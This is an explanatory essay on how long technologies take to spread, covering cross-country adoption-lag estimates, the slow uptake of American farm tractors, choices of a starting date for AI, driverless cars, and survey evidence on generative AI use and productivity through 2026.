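Few countries recorded when they first used a telephone or a truck, but many recorded quantities, such as the number of telephones, the tonnage of steamships or the electricity they generated. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used such records for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of its adoption curve there.

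They treat a technology as a growing family of versions. Soon after a technology arrives, a country has few versions of it, so each new one adds a lot. Later ones add less, and the growth of use slows down. Leaving out an adjustment for income per person, the curve is:

log of use = a + log of national output + b × t + c × log(t − T)

Here t is the year and T is the year the technology arrived. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The level, a, differs from country to country, but b and c are the same everywhere. The last term bends the curve because it rises steeply just after T and then flattens.

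If c is 1, and we ignore the growth of the economy and the trend b, use is proportional to the number of years since the technology arrived. In a country where it arrived in 1900, use doubles between 1910 and 1920, as the years since arrival go from 10 to 20. In a country where it arrived in 1860, use grows by only a fifth in the same decade, as the years since arrival go from 50 to 60. An economist who knows c can work out both arrival dates from the two growth rates alone.

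The amount of use doesn't affect a technology's estimated arrival date. Comin and Mestieri (2017) explain in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that a late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, while a low intensity of use shifts it down.

Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and applied them to every other country. For steamships and motorships, which they date from a 1788 American patent, the curves imply that the technology reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The American values fit some cases poorly. For example, telegraph use eventually fell in the United States, so a curve based on American data is a poor fit for countries where it was still growing.

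### The averages

Comin and Hobijn found an average adoption lag of 45 years. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) had estimated an average of 47 years and a median of 35. The average was higher because some lags were very long. Comin and Mestieri later found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

The newest estimates come from economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 41 years. All these studies use the same basic method and much of the same historical data, so their similar results do not independently confirm one another.

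| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Range for the middle 80 percent of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (for spinning cotton) | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 62 to 69 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The overall average depends on how many old technologies the sample contains. Weighted by number of countries, the average lag is 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 17 years for later ones. Nearly two-thirds of the estimates are for the older group. The paper's abstract gives 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but that figure is closer to the average for all inventions since 1950. The only two post-2000 technologies in the sample, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

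The 41-year average also includes many poor countries. Advanced economies typically adopted a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average, so it is a poor guide to when a new technology will reach the United States or Germany. Differences between technologies explain 58 percent of the variation in lags on their own, compared with 28 percent for differences between countries.

### The trend towards shorter lags

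Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later had adoption lags 4.3 years shorter on average. Lags shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. They warned that it "cannot go on forever". At that rate, a 45-year lag would disappear in about a century.

Fink and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the lag, which avoids that problem because the lag shrinks by a constant percentage and never reaches zero:

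log of lag = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For electricity, which they date from the first commercial power station in 1882, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 0.0111 × 62 = 3.66, and e^3.66 is about 39 years. The lag halves with every 62 years of later invention. Fink and colleagues also fitted separate lines for advanced and developing economies. The table shows what the three lines imply, in years:

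| Year of invention | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 39 | 26 | 44 |
| 1956 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| 2022 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The line for all countries explains just under half of the variation in the logarithm of the lags, and its estimates for some technologies are far off. It gives a lag of 35 years for a technology invented in 1892, but the average for the tractor, which dates from that year, is 65 years. For 1973 it gives 14 years, which is right for personal computers and mobile phones. But electric cars, which Fink and colleagues also date from 1973, took 37 years.

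Applying the line to AI requires choosing a date of invention. If the date is 1956, a common choice, the line implies that AI would have reached the typical country by 1973. If the date is 2022, the line implies a lag of about 8 years. But the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had users in virtually every country within days, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*.

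The separate lines also show that the trend is unreliable when extended this far. They cross at about 1980, after which they imply that new technologies reach developing economies first, but in the data advanced economies still tend to get them first.

A line fitted only to inventions after 1990 is much steeper and gives a lag of 1.6 years for 2022, but extended backwards it gives electricity a lag of more than 4,500 years. The line is based on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G standards for mobile phones. Each standard improved a service that many countries already had, and the data include everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

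Neither 8 years nor 1.6 years is therefore a sound forecast for AI. But the trend makes 41 years hard to defend as the normal arrival time for a technology invented today, especially one that people can use over an existing network.

### What the lags leave out

A technology arrives in a country much earlier than the dates that matter most for the economy. Personal computers reached the average country in 1987, after a 14-year lag counted from 1973. That was the year of Solow's remark and eight years before the American productivity surge. The internet's average lag was six years, which puts its arrival in 1989, before the World Wide Web was open to the public and more than a decade before half of American homes were online.

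Many countries still make little use of technologies they have had for decades. Fink and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for the size of their economies, developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, and cars about a quarter as intensively. Comin and Mestieri found that the lag between a technology reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they use it has widened. They attribute much of the growth in the income gap during the twentieth century to this difference in use.

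These researchers mostly wanted to explain why some countries are richer than others. Comin and Hobijn estimate that adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. In their model, each year of delay lowers a country's income by about 2 percent, so receiving every technology 35 years late would roughly halve it. The calculation compares countries in the long run and does not measure how soon after an invention its benefits appear.

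The choice of technologies also affects the average. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies, many more than the later studies used. Fink and colleagues included only major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. An invention that never caught on has no lag to include, so their average does not measure how likely a new technology is to spread.

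Selection also exaggerates the trend towards shorter lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, so an invention of 2009 could have a lag of at most 14 years. A technology from the same year that will take 50 years to spread is not in the sample yet. Solar power and electric cars, with average lags of 56 and 37 years, spent decades as minor technologies, and the same study done in 2000 would probably have left them out. Without them, the average lag for inventions since 1950 would fall from about 17 years to 12.

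Many of the estimates also failed basic quality tests. Fink and colleagues kept 1,275 of their 2,233 estimates, or 57 percent. They rejected those that were too imprecise and those that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The share that passed ranged from all 19 estimates for liver transplants to 20 of 117 for fertiliser. Comin and Hobijn kept about two-thirds of their estimates and blamed the failures on noisy data, upheavals such as civil wars, and records that began long after a technology had arrived.

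The tests reject impossibly short lags but set no similar limit on long ones, so the remaining errors probably raise the average. The ten-year allowance is also large compared with recent lags, and some accepted estimates have the internet arriving about nine years before its invention.

Some of the estimated lags may depend on when record-keeping began. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years for tractors, invented in 1892, and all 51 years for fertiliser, invented in 1910. Both put arrival in 1961, which suggests that the data for many countries start in that year. The formula uses the logarithm of the years since arrival, so it can't put an arrival later than a country's first record, and many of the estimates seem to be at that limit. The median lags for electric cars and 4G also put arrival in the first year of their data, 2010 and 2012 respectively.

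Finally, the researchers had to choose a date for each invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype urban electric car. The Department of Energy describes that prototype as part of a renewed interest in electric vehicles. According to the car website GreenCars, the English inventor Thomas Parker built the first production electric car in 1884. Roos reports on History.com that a third of the 160 cars at an American motor show in 1900 were electric. Counting from 1884 would raise the average lag for electric cars from 37 to 126 years, the longest of all 31 technologies.

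The 1973 date is reasonable for modern electric cars, but Fink and colleagues date technologies inconsistently. They count solar power from a laboratory cell and the mobile phone from the first call on a portable phone, but 2G, 3G and 4G from the first commercial service. Starting the newest technologies at a later stage of development shortens their lags and so makes the downward trend steeper.

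### Why American farmers waited for the tractor

After a technology reaches a country, it still has to spread within it. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014), which examines the famously slow spread of tractors on American farms, cites a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual users.

Economists often attribute such delays to frictions, obstacles that keep people from adopting an otherwise profitable technology. A farmer might not know about the tractor, might be unable to borrow money for one, or might need time to learn to use it. Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether frictions were needed to explain the tractor's slow spread.

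Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give two measures of how far it had spread:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| 1960 | 72.3% (1959) | 96.6% |

Tractors supplied most of the power on farms by 1940, but most farms did not have one until the early 1950s. Larger farms tended to buy them first, and a tractor was more powerful than a horse. Tractors therefore reached majority use more than a decade later when measured by share of farms than by share of horsepower.

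The tractor's inflation-adjusted price had fallen sharply by 1920 and was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. If price were all that mattered, farmers would have bought tractors as quickly in the 1920s as they did later. One study of the corn belt in 1929 concluded that for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

However, tractors had improved greatly by 1950. Early tractors were enormous and could plough a field but not work between rows of growing crops. The first general-purpose model appeared in 1924, and rubber tyres followed in 1932. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.

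Wages mattered too, because farming with horses took more labour. Suppose a farm's horses cost $200 a year and require 1,000 hours of work, while a tractor costs $400 and requires 500 hours. At 30 cents an hour, the horses cost $500 in total and the tractor $550, so the farmer keeps the horses. At 60 cents, the horses cost $800 and the tractor $700, so the farmer switches to the tractor even though its price and quality haven't changed. Actual farm wages, adjusted for inflation, stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

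Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers rent whatever combination of tractors, horses, labour and land is most profitable each year. No farmer in the model lacks credit, needs time to learn or hesitates to give up horses. Using actual wages, prices, interest rates and changes in tractor quality, the model predicted numbers of tractors close to the real ones from 1910 to 1960. When Manuelli and Seshadri kept wages at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they kept tractor quality at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few, especially after 1940.

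The close match is limited evidence for the model because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from how farmers divided their work between the two. The number of farm workers is a better test because they did not fit the model to its yearly figures. The model reproduced the sharp fall in farm workers in the 1940s and 1950s, and the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers over the whole period was 0.73.

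The model was less accurate for horses, whose numbers fell more slowly after 1940 than it predicted. Olmstead and Rhode explain that horses and tractors coexisted for so long because farmers only gradually replaced the equipment they already owned. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. These farmers were in a similar position to factory owners who kept a working steam plant.

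Olmstead and Rhode also emphasise farm size. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had increased the land they farmed, by about 120 acres on average. Finding that land could take time, a friction that Manuelli and Seshadri's model leaves out. Their result shows that improving machines and changing wages could explain most of the slow spread, but it does not show that frictions were absent. They also take the tractor's improvement as given and do not ask whether manufacturers could have improved it sooner.

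Still, the study is evidence against the common view that lags are long because people are slow to accept new things. Many farmers in the 1920s may have been right to keep their horses, like the Lancashire mill owners who kept the older type of steam engine. If habit caused the delay, we would expect the next technology to take about as long, however good it was. But if the early machines weren't yet worth buying, the delay depends on how quickly they improve and what the alternative costs. An average lag combines both kinds of delay, so it can't show how long people will take to adopt a technology that improves much faster than the tractor did.

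Other cases fit this explanation. An American company built a diesel locomotive in 1924, but railways did not adopt diesels widely until the 1940s and 1950s, when the engines had improved and wages had risen. In India, banks replaced tellers with cash machines quickly, and Manuelli and Seshadri, in a preliminary analysis, attribute most of that to the machines' price relative to wages. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2018) describes research on 12 industrial innovations in which profitability, the size of the investment and differences between industries explained the speed of adoption very well. Manuelli and Seshadri call it an open question how far their findings on tractors apply to other technologies.

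## AI from the 1950s to 2022, and the choice of a starting date

Researchers gave artificial intelligence its name in 1956, and ChatGPT brought it to a mass audience 66 years later. That lag falls within the range of 40 to 100 years. But the design ChatGPT uses dates from 2017, and counting from that year gives a lag of five years.

### Seven candidates

Most of the candidate inventions concern neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. The last column counts the years from each invention to 2022. ChatGPT was released that November and, according to WIPO, reached 100 million users within a month. The more common estimate is two months, which would move the endpoint to 2023 and add a year to each lag.

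| Year | Event | Contribution | Years to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Artificial neuron | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described, on paper, a unit that switches on when its inputs pass a threshold | 79 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | A summer meeting in New Hampshire gave the field its name and a research programme | 66 |
| 1958 | Perceptron | Frank Rosenblatt's network learned from examples to tell simple patterns apart | 64 |
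| 1986 | Backpropagation | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with many layers | 36 |
| 2012 | Image-recognition result | A neural network won a contest with an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up | 10 |
| 2017 | Transformer | Google researchers designed a network that handles all the words of a passage at once, so it can learn from far more text | 5 |
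| 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI let anyone use a large language model by typing ordinary sentences | 0 |

The main case for an early date is that today's systems still use the old ideas. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. To train the network, a computer measures the error E in its output and changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

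new w = old w − step size × (change in E per unit change in w)

Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. An input of 2 gives an output of 1, but the right answer is 3. If the error E is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, E changes at a rate of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to 0.9, and the output rises to 1.8. Backpropagation finds this rate of change for every weight in a network by working backwards from the output, and large language models still learn this way.

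The network that won the 2012 contest was also trained by backpropagation. It had 60 million weights, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and trained for about a week on two graphics chips. Nobody in 1986 had that much data or computing power. On this view, AI existed for decades before data and computing power became cheap enough to make it practical, much as many American factories didn't switch to electricity until it became cheap.

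But researchers were also inventing during the wait. The transformer was a new design, and so were several of the methods that made it practical to train networks with many layers. The earliest dates also come before anyone had made the technology work, which is an ordinary test of invention. McCulloch and Pitts had a theory. Dartmouth was a meeting, and much of the interest there was in programs that followed explicit rules, a different method from the one behind ChatGPT. Rosenblatt's perceptron did work, but a single layer of adjustable weights can learn only simple distinctions.

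Earlier systems were also narrower. A network trained to read digits could not translate text, and each new use needed its own data and training. A large language model can do both tasks, and many others, from written instructions, which makes it much easier to call general-purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for any new method that improves what AI can do, and give large language models as their example. Under that definition, AI is a series of inventions, each with its own delay before it has a practical effect.

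The cross-country studies do not provide a single rule for choosing AI's starting date, because Fink and colleagues date some inventions from a laboratory version and others from a commercial launch. AI would date from the perceptron or the first working transformer under the laboratory rule, and from a product such as ChatGPT under the commercial one.

### Faraday's date or Edison's

The starting date for electricity is also a matter of choice. Faraday's generator of 1831 is comparable to the perceptron, since it worked and contained the basic principle but had little use in business. Edison's power stations of 1881 let customers buy electricity without making it themselves. The closest equivalent in AI came in either 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 over the internet, or 2022.

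The familiar forty-year lag for electricity starts with Edison's commercial service, while AI's 66-year lag starts with a research meeting at Dartmouth. Counting from early research in both cases, electricity took 88 years from Faraday to supply half of American factory power, and AI took 64 years from the perceptron to reach mass use. Counting from Edison and from GPT-3's release, the lags are 38 years and two years. Even these comparisons are uneven, because the 100 million users counted as mass use of AI were little more than 1 percent of the world's population, far from a majority.

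The starting date also changes what the rule of 40 to 100 years predicts. The rule puts AI's practical effect between 1996 and 2056 if AI dates from 1956, and between 2057 and 2117 if it dates from 2017. An effect today would be unremarkable under the earlier date, so anyone who cites the rule to predict a long wait has to use the later one. But if AI was invented in 2017, it reached 100 million people within about five years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it must spread slowly.

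The later starting date is better for comparing AI with Edison's electricity or the commercial internet. Counting from the earlier one shows how long a research idea can take to become a useful product.

### AI at work before ChatGPT

AI was in practical use long before 2022, though probably few of the people it served noticed. Most of the figures below on the scale of its use come from the companies themselves.

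| Use | Start | Scale | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation | 1980 | savings of about $25 million a year by 1986 | hand-written rules |
| Detecting card fraud (Falcon) | 1992 | about 2.5 billion payment cards in the 2010s | neural network |
| Reading cheques | 1996 | several million cheques a day by 1998 | neural network |
| Recommending products and films | late 1990s | about 80 percent of viewing hours on Netflix by 2015 | mostly statistics on customers' choices |
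| Translating (Google) | 2006 | over 500 million users in 2016 | statistics, then neural networks from 2016 |
| Interpreting web searches (Google) | 2015 | nearly all English-language searches by 2020 | neural networks, including a transformer from 2019 |

Whether these uses count depends on how the technology is defined. The program at Digital Equipment shares little with ChatGPT except the name "AI". Fraud detection and cheque reading used neural networks trained on examples, so they count if the starting date is the invention of the perceptron or backpropagation. Both were commercial products in the 1990s, so neural networks had practical uses well before 2022. They do not count as early uses of a general-purpose language model, because each system did one job.

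Google's search engine is harder to reconcile with the late date. In 2019 Google began using a transformer called BERT to interpret about one in ten American searches in English, and within a year it had extended this to almost all English searches. Hundreds of millions of people were therefore using transformers by 2020, without choosing to and mostly without knowing it. If that counts as mass use, the lag from 2017 was about three years.

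These systems had no visible effect on national productivity. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, while most of them were spreading. Spotting stolen cards and choosing films are valuable, but these tasks are a small part of the economy, as steam power was before 1830.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars took much longer to become a product. In 1960 American engineers let reporters try cars that followed electrical cables in the road, and expected to sell the system by 1975. Carnegie Mellon University began building its first camera-guided car, Navlab 1, in 1986, and by 1989 its researchers were using a neural network to steer. In 1995 Navlab 5 steered itself for 98.2 percent of a 2,850-mile journey across America, while people worked the accelerator and brakes.

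A person had to steer for the other 50 miles or so. Waymo, Google's sister company, estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 265,000 miles. A driverless car has to be at least that reliable, so Navlab 5 was much further from a taxi service than a reader might conclude from the 98.2 percent figure.

In 2004 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest over a 150-mile desert course. No vehicle finished, and the best covered 7.3 miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million with Stanley, a converted Volkswagen. But the desert had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than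 people* (2026) dates the first driverless service for the public, in Phoenix, to 2020. First commercial use came 34 years after Navlab 1 and 15 years after Stanley.

Waymo's weekly rides then doubled about every five months until April 2025, but only about once in the following nineteen months. They rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. In November 2026 they were still just over half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

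Figures from California's regulator show a similar slowdown. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than in April. In the third quarter, its cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, so the service still needs people, though far fewer than one per car.

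Waymo's driverless cars have a strong safety record. The company calculates that over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of an expected 58). IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 percent, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and a 68 percent reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police. The 68 percent figure rests on only 64 crashes, and results varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

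Waymo's comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where its cars have recently had trouble. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended them in several cities in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones; the day before, it had stopped all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into floodwater. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says nobody was hurt and no car crashed in these incidents.

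According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, and its cars still run on city streets. But the suspension shows how a car can be safer than people on average and still fail at something most drivers manage easily. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed by Sataua, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by earlier versions are an imperfect guide to the safety of the current cars. He thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

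Narayanan uses self-driving to show how adoption limits innovation, because AI has to learn some things by doing them. The commentary *Lab vs. Life* describes this as a loop in which developers can improve an invention only with feedback from its use. The loop is slow for cars because a company cannot responsibly put an unreliable one on the road to see what goes wrong. It did not slow ChatGPT, which OpenAI released while it still made frequent mistakes. The long delay in driverless cars is therefore a better guide to AI in other dangerous physical work than to AI that writes text or code.

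### The four dates

The table uses the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as the early starting date for AI, because people cite it most often, and the 2017 transformer as the late one. For both starting dates, majority use came after 2022 if we count only people who knew they were using AI. In the Gallup survey mentioned earlier, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025. If we also counted AI inside search engines and shops, majority use would date from the 2010s for the early start.

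Driverless cars are nowhere near majority use. All the driverless miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026 add up to less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive in a year.

| | AI, counting from Dartmouth | AI, counting from the transformer | Driverless cars, counting from Navlab 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1956 | 2017 | 1986 |
| First commercial use | by 1980 | by 2019 | 2020 |
| Majority use | about 2025 (American workers) | about 2025 (American workers) | not reached |
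| Productivity effect | none visible by 2022 | none visible by 2022 | none visible by 2026 |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | more than 66 years | more than 5 years | more than 40 years |

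## Generative AI since 2022

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most Americans of working age use generative AI, but they use it for only about a twentieth of their working hours. National productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. People who make claims about the speed of AI often cite one of these measures (adoption, intensity of use or productivity) and assume the others match it.

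### How many people and firms use it

ChatGPT alone has passed one billion users, according to Enterprise DNA, a site that collects AI statistics. That is about one in eight people in the world, though the figure does not measure how often they use it.

The most detailed American figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming build from a repeated national survey of people aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of people in this age group used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of all those with jobs used it for work.

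Workplace use had been higher in May, at 45.2 percent, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). In November 2025 it was 40.7 percent. Each survey has roughly 4,500 respondents, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall of almost five points after May. Summer holidays may have contributed, since the time workers save with AI also dipped slightly in the third quarter of 2025. One survey isn't enough to show that workplace use has peaked.

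Fewer firms than workers report using AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the results since November 2025.

| Survey period | What the bureau asked about | Firms using it |
|---|---|---|
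| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| To 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The jump in late 2025 came from the new wording, which added uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. In the last change, the Census Bureau only replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in its questions, following an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The figure in the first survey with the new term was 24.2 percent, so the change seems to have made little difference.

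The share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026, a period in which the wording of the survey question did not change. If the share follows a logistic curve towards 100 percent at that pace, it will pass 50 percent around the end of 2028.

### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different numbers. An analysis by the US Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. Recent estimates still vary widely. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, twice the share of firms that the Census Bureau found using it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms were using it even before then.

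Firm size explains part of the difference. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every employer equally, and most employers are very small. If nine firms have 5 workers each, a tenth has 255, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 85 percent of workers have an employer that does. In the Bureau's survey, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21 to 23 percent of those with fewer than 20.

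The samples differ too. The St. Louis Fed's figure comes from customers of Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to companies. Firms that choose such a product are probably quicker than average to buy other new software. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives and counted any kind of AI, including older kinds that analyse data or control robots.

Survey results depend as much on the period asked about as on who is sampled. Counting only firms that used AI in the past two weeks is a stricter test than Gallup's, whose figure of 50 percent includes workers who use it a few times a year. Surveys of workers also count people who use a chatbot without telling their employer. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported in August 2026 that 55 percent of workers use AI on the job according to the Census Bureau's own data, more than double the bureau's figure for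 firms.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* points out that respondents may not count AI inside other software, such as autocomplete, so all these surveys can miss AI that people use without noticing. The lab also finds that two surveys of workplace use now show an increase and one shows a decrease.

The Census Bureau's series is the best of these for comparing firms over time, as long as one compares only answers to the same question. For workers, the tracker has the advantage of also measuring how much they use AI.

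### How much they use it, and how much time it saves

In August 2026, American workers used generative AI for 5.3 percent of their working hours, an average that includes people who never use it. If users work typical hours, they spend about 13 percent of their working hours with AI, or around five hours of a 40-hour week.

Few people use generative AI constantly. The Stanford lab reports that nearly 90 percent of users use it every week, at work or privately, but only a quarter use it every day. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

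AI use is also limited within most occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked the survey answers to detailed occupations and tasks in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* The St. Louis Fed's summary of the same title (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. At least half of workers use AI in fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI, which suggests that the technology could spread much further even without improving.

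To measure time saved, the survey asks people who used AI for their job last week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Dividing the hours saved by the hours of use gives the saving per hour, and multiplying works in the other direction:

share of hours with AI × time saved per hour of use = share of all hours saved

In the third quarter of 2024, workers used AI for 4.1 percent of their hours and saved about 0.39 hours for each hour of use, a saving of 1.6 percent of all hours. In August 2026, they used it for 5.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.40 hours for each hour of use, a saving of 2.1 percent. The 2024 figures, and those for the second quarter of 2026, come from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

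| | Hours with AI | Saved per hour of use | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd quarter, 2024 | 4.1% | 23 minutes | 1.6% |
| 2nd quarter, 2026 | 6.3% | 21 minutes | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 5.3% | 24 minutes | 2.1% |

If workers put all the time they save into equally productive work, output per hour would be about 2.1 percent higher than without generative AI. The economists used a more cautious conversion in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). In late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours. About 28 percent of workers used AI, so the savings equaled 1.5 percent of all hours, but the paper estimates a gain of 1.1 percent for the whole workforce. Applying the same ratio to the newest figure would lower it from 2.1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

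The saving per hour of use has barely changed since 2024, although AI models have improved greatly. One reason may be that survey respondents choose from brackets, the highest of which is "more than 4" extra hours, according to the note to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Someone whose AI agent does 20 hours of programming falls into the same bracket as someone who saves five. By November 2024, a fifth of weekly users were already saving four hours or more, according to ITIF's *Frequent generative AI users report saving hours weekly at work* (2025). The survey is therefore poor at detecting the very large savings one would expect from better agents.

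Other errors push the estimate up. People can overestimate how much time they save. Frey cites a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The trial is weak evidence about the much better tools of late 2026, but it shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* raises another possible problem with estimates of this kind, which is that workers may spend the saved time on longer breaks.

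### National productivity

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. From the second quarter to the third it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020.

A single quarter is weak evidence because the estimates change so much. BLS first estimated the quarterly rate at 3.6 percent, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year at 2.1 percent.

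Labour productivity growth is steadier when averaged over several years. It has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but the period begins three years before ChatGPT, and the new rate is only slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. There has been little improvement in manufacturing, where electricity's productivity surge took place, and output per hour there fell by 0.1 percent over the latest year.

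The survey figures give a rough idea of how much AI could have added. What matters for growth is the change in time saved, not its level. Workers saved 1.75 percent of their hours in the third quarter of 2025 and 2.1 percent in August 2026:

2.1 − 1.75 = 0.35 percentage points in a year

Comparing the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 gives 0.54 points. If the answers are accurate and workers use the saved time well, AI contributed between a third and a half of a point to annual growth. From 1991 to 1995, when economists were still looking for the effect of information technology, each year's additional equipment contributed a similar amount, 0.48 points. The BLS has just revised growth over the year by 0.3 points, which is close to the smaller estimate for AI, so nobody could identify such a contribution from the national total alone.

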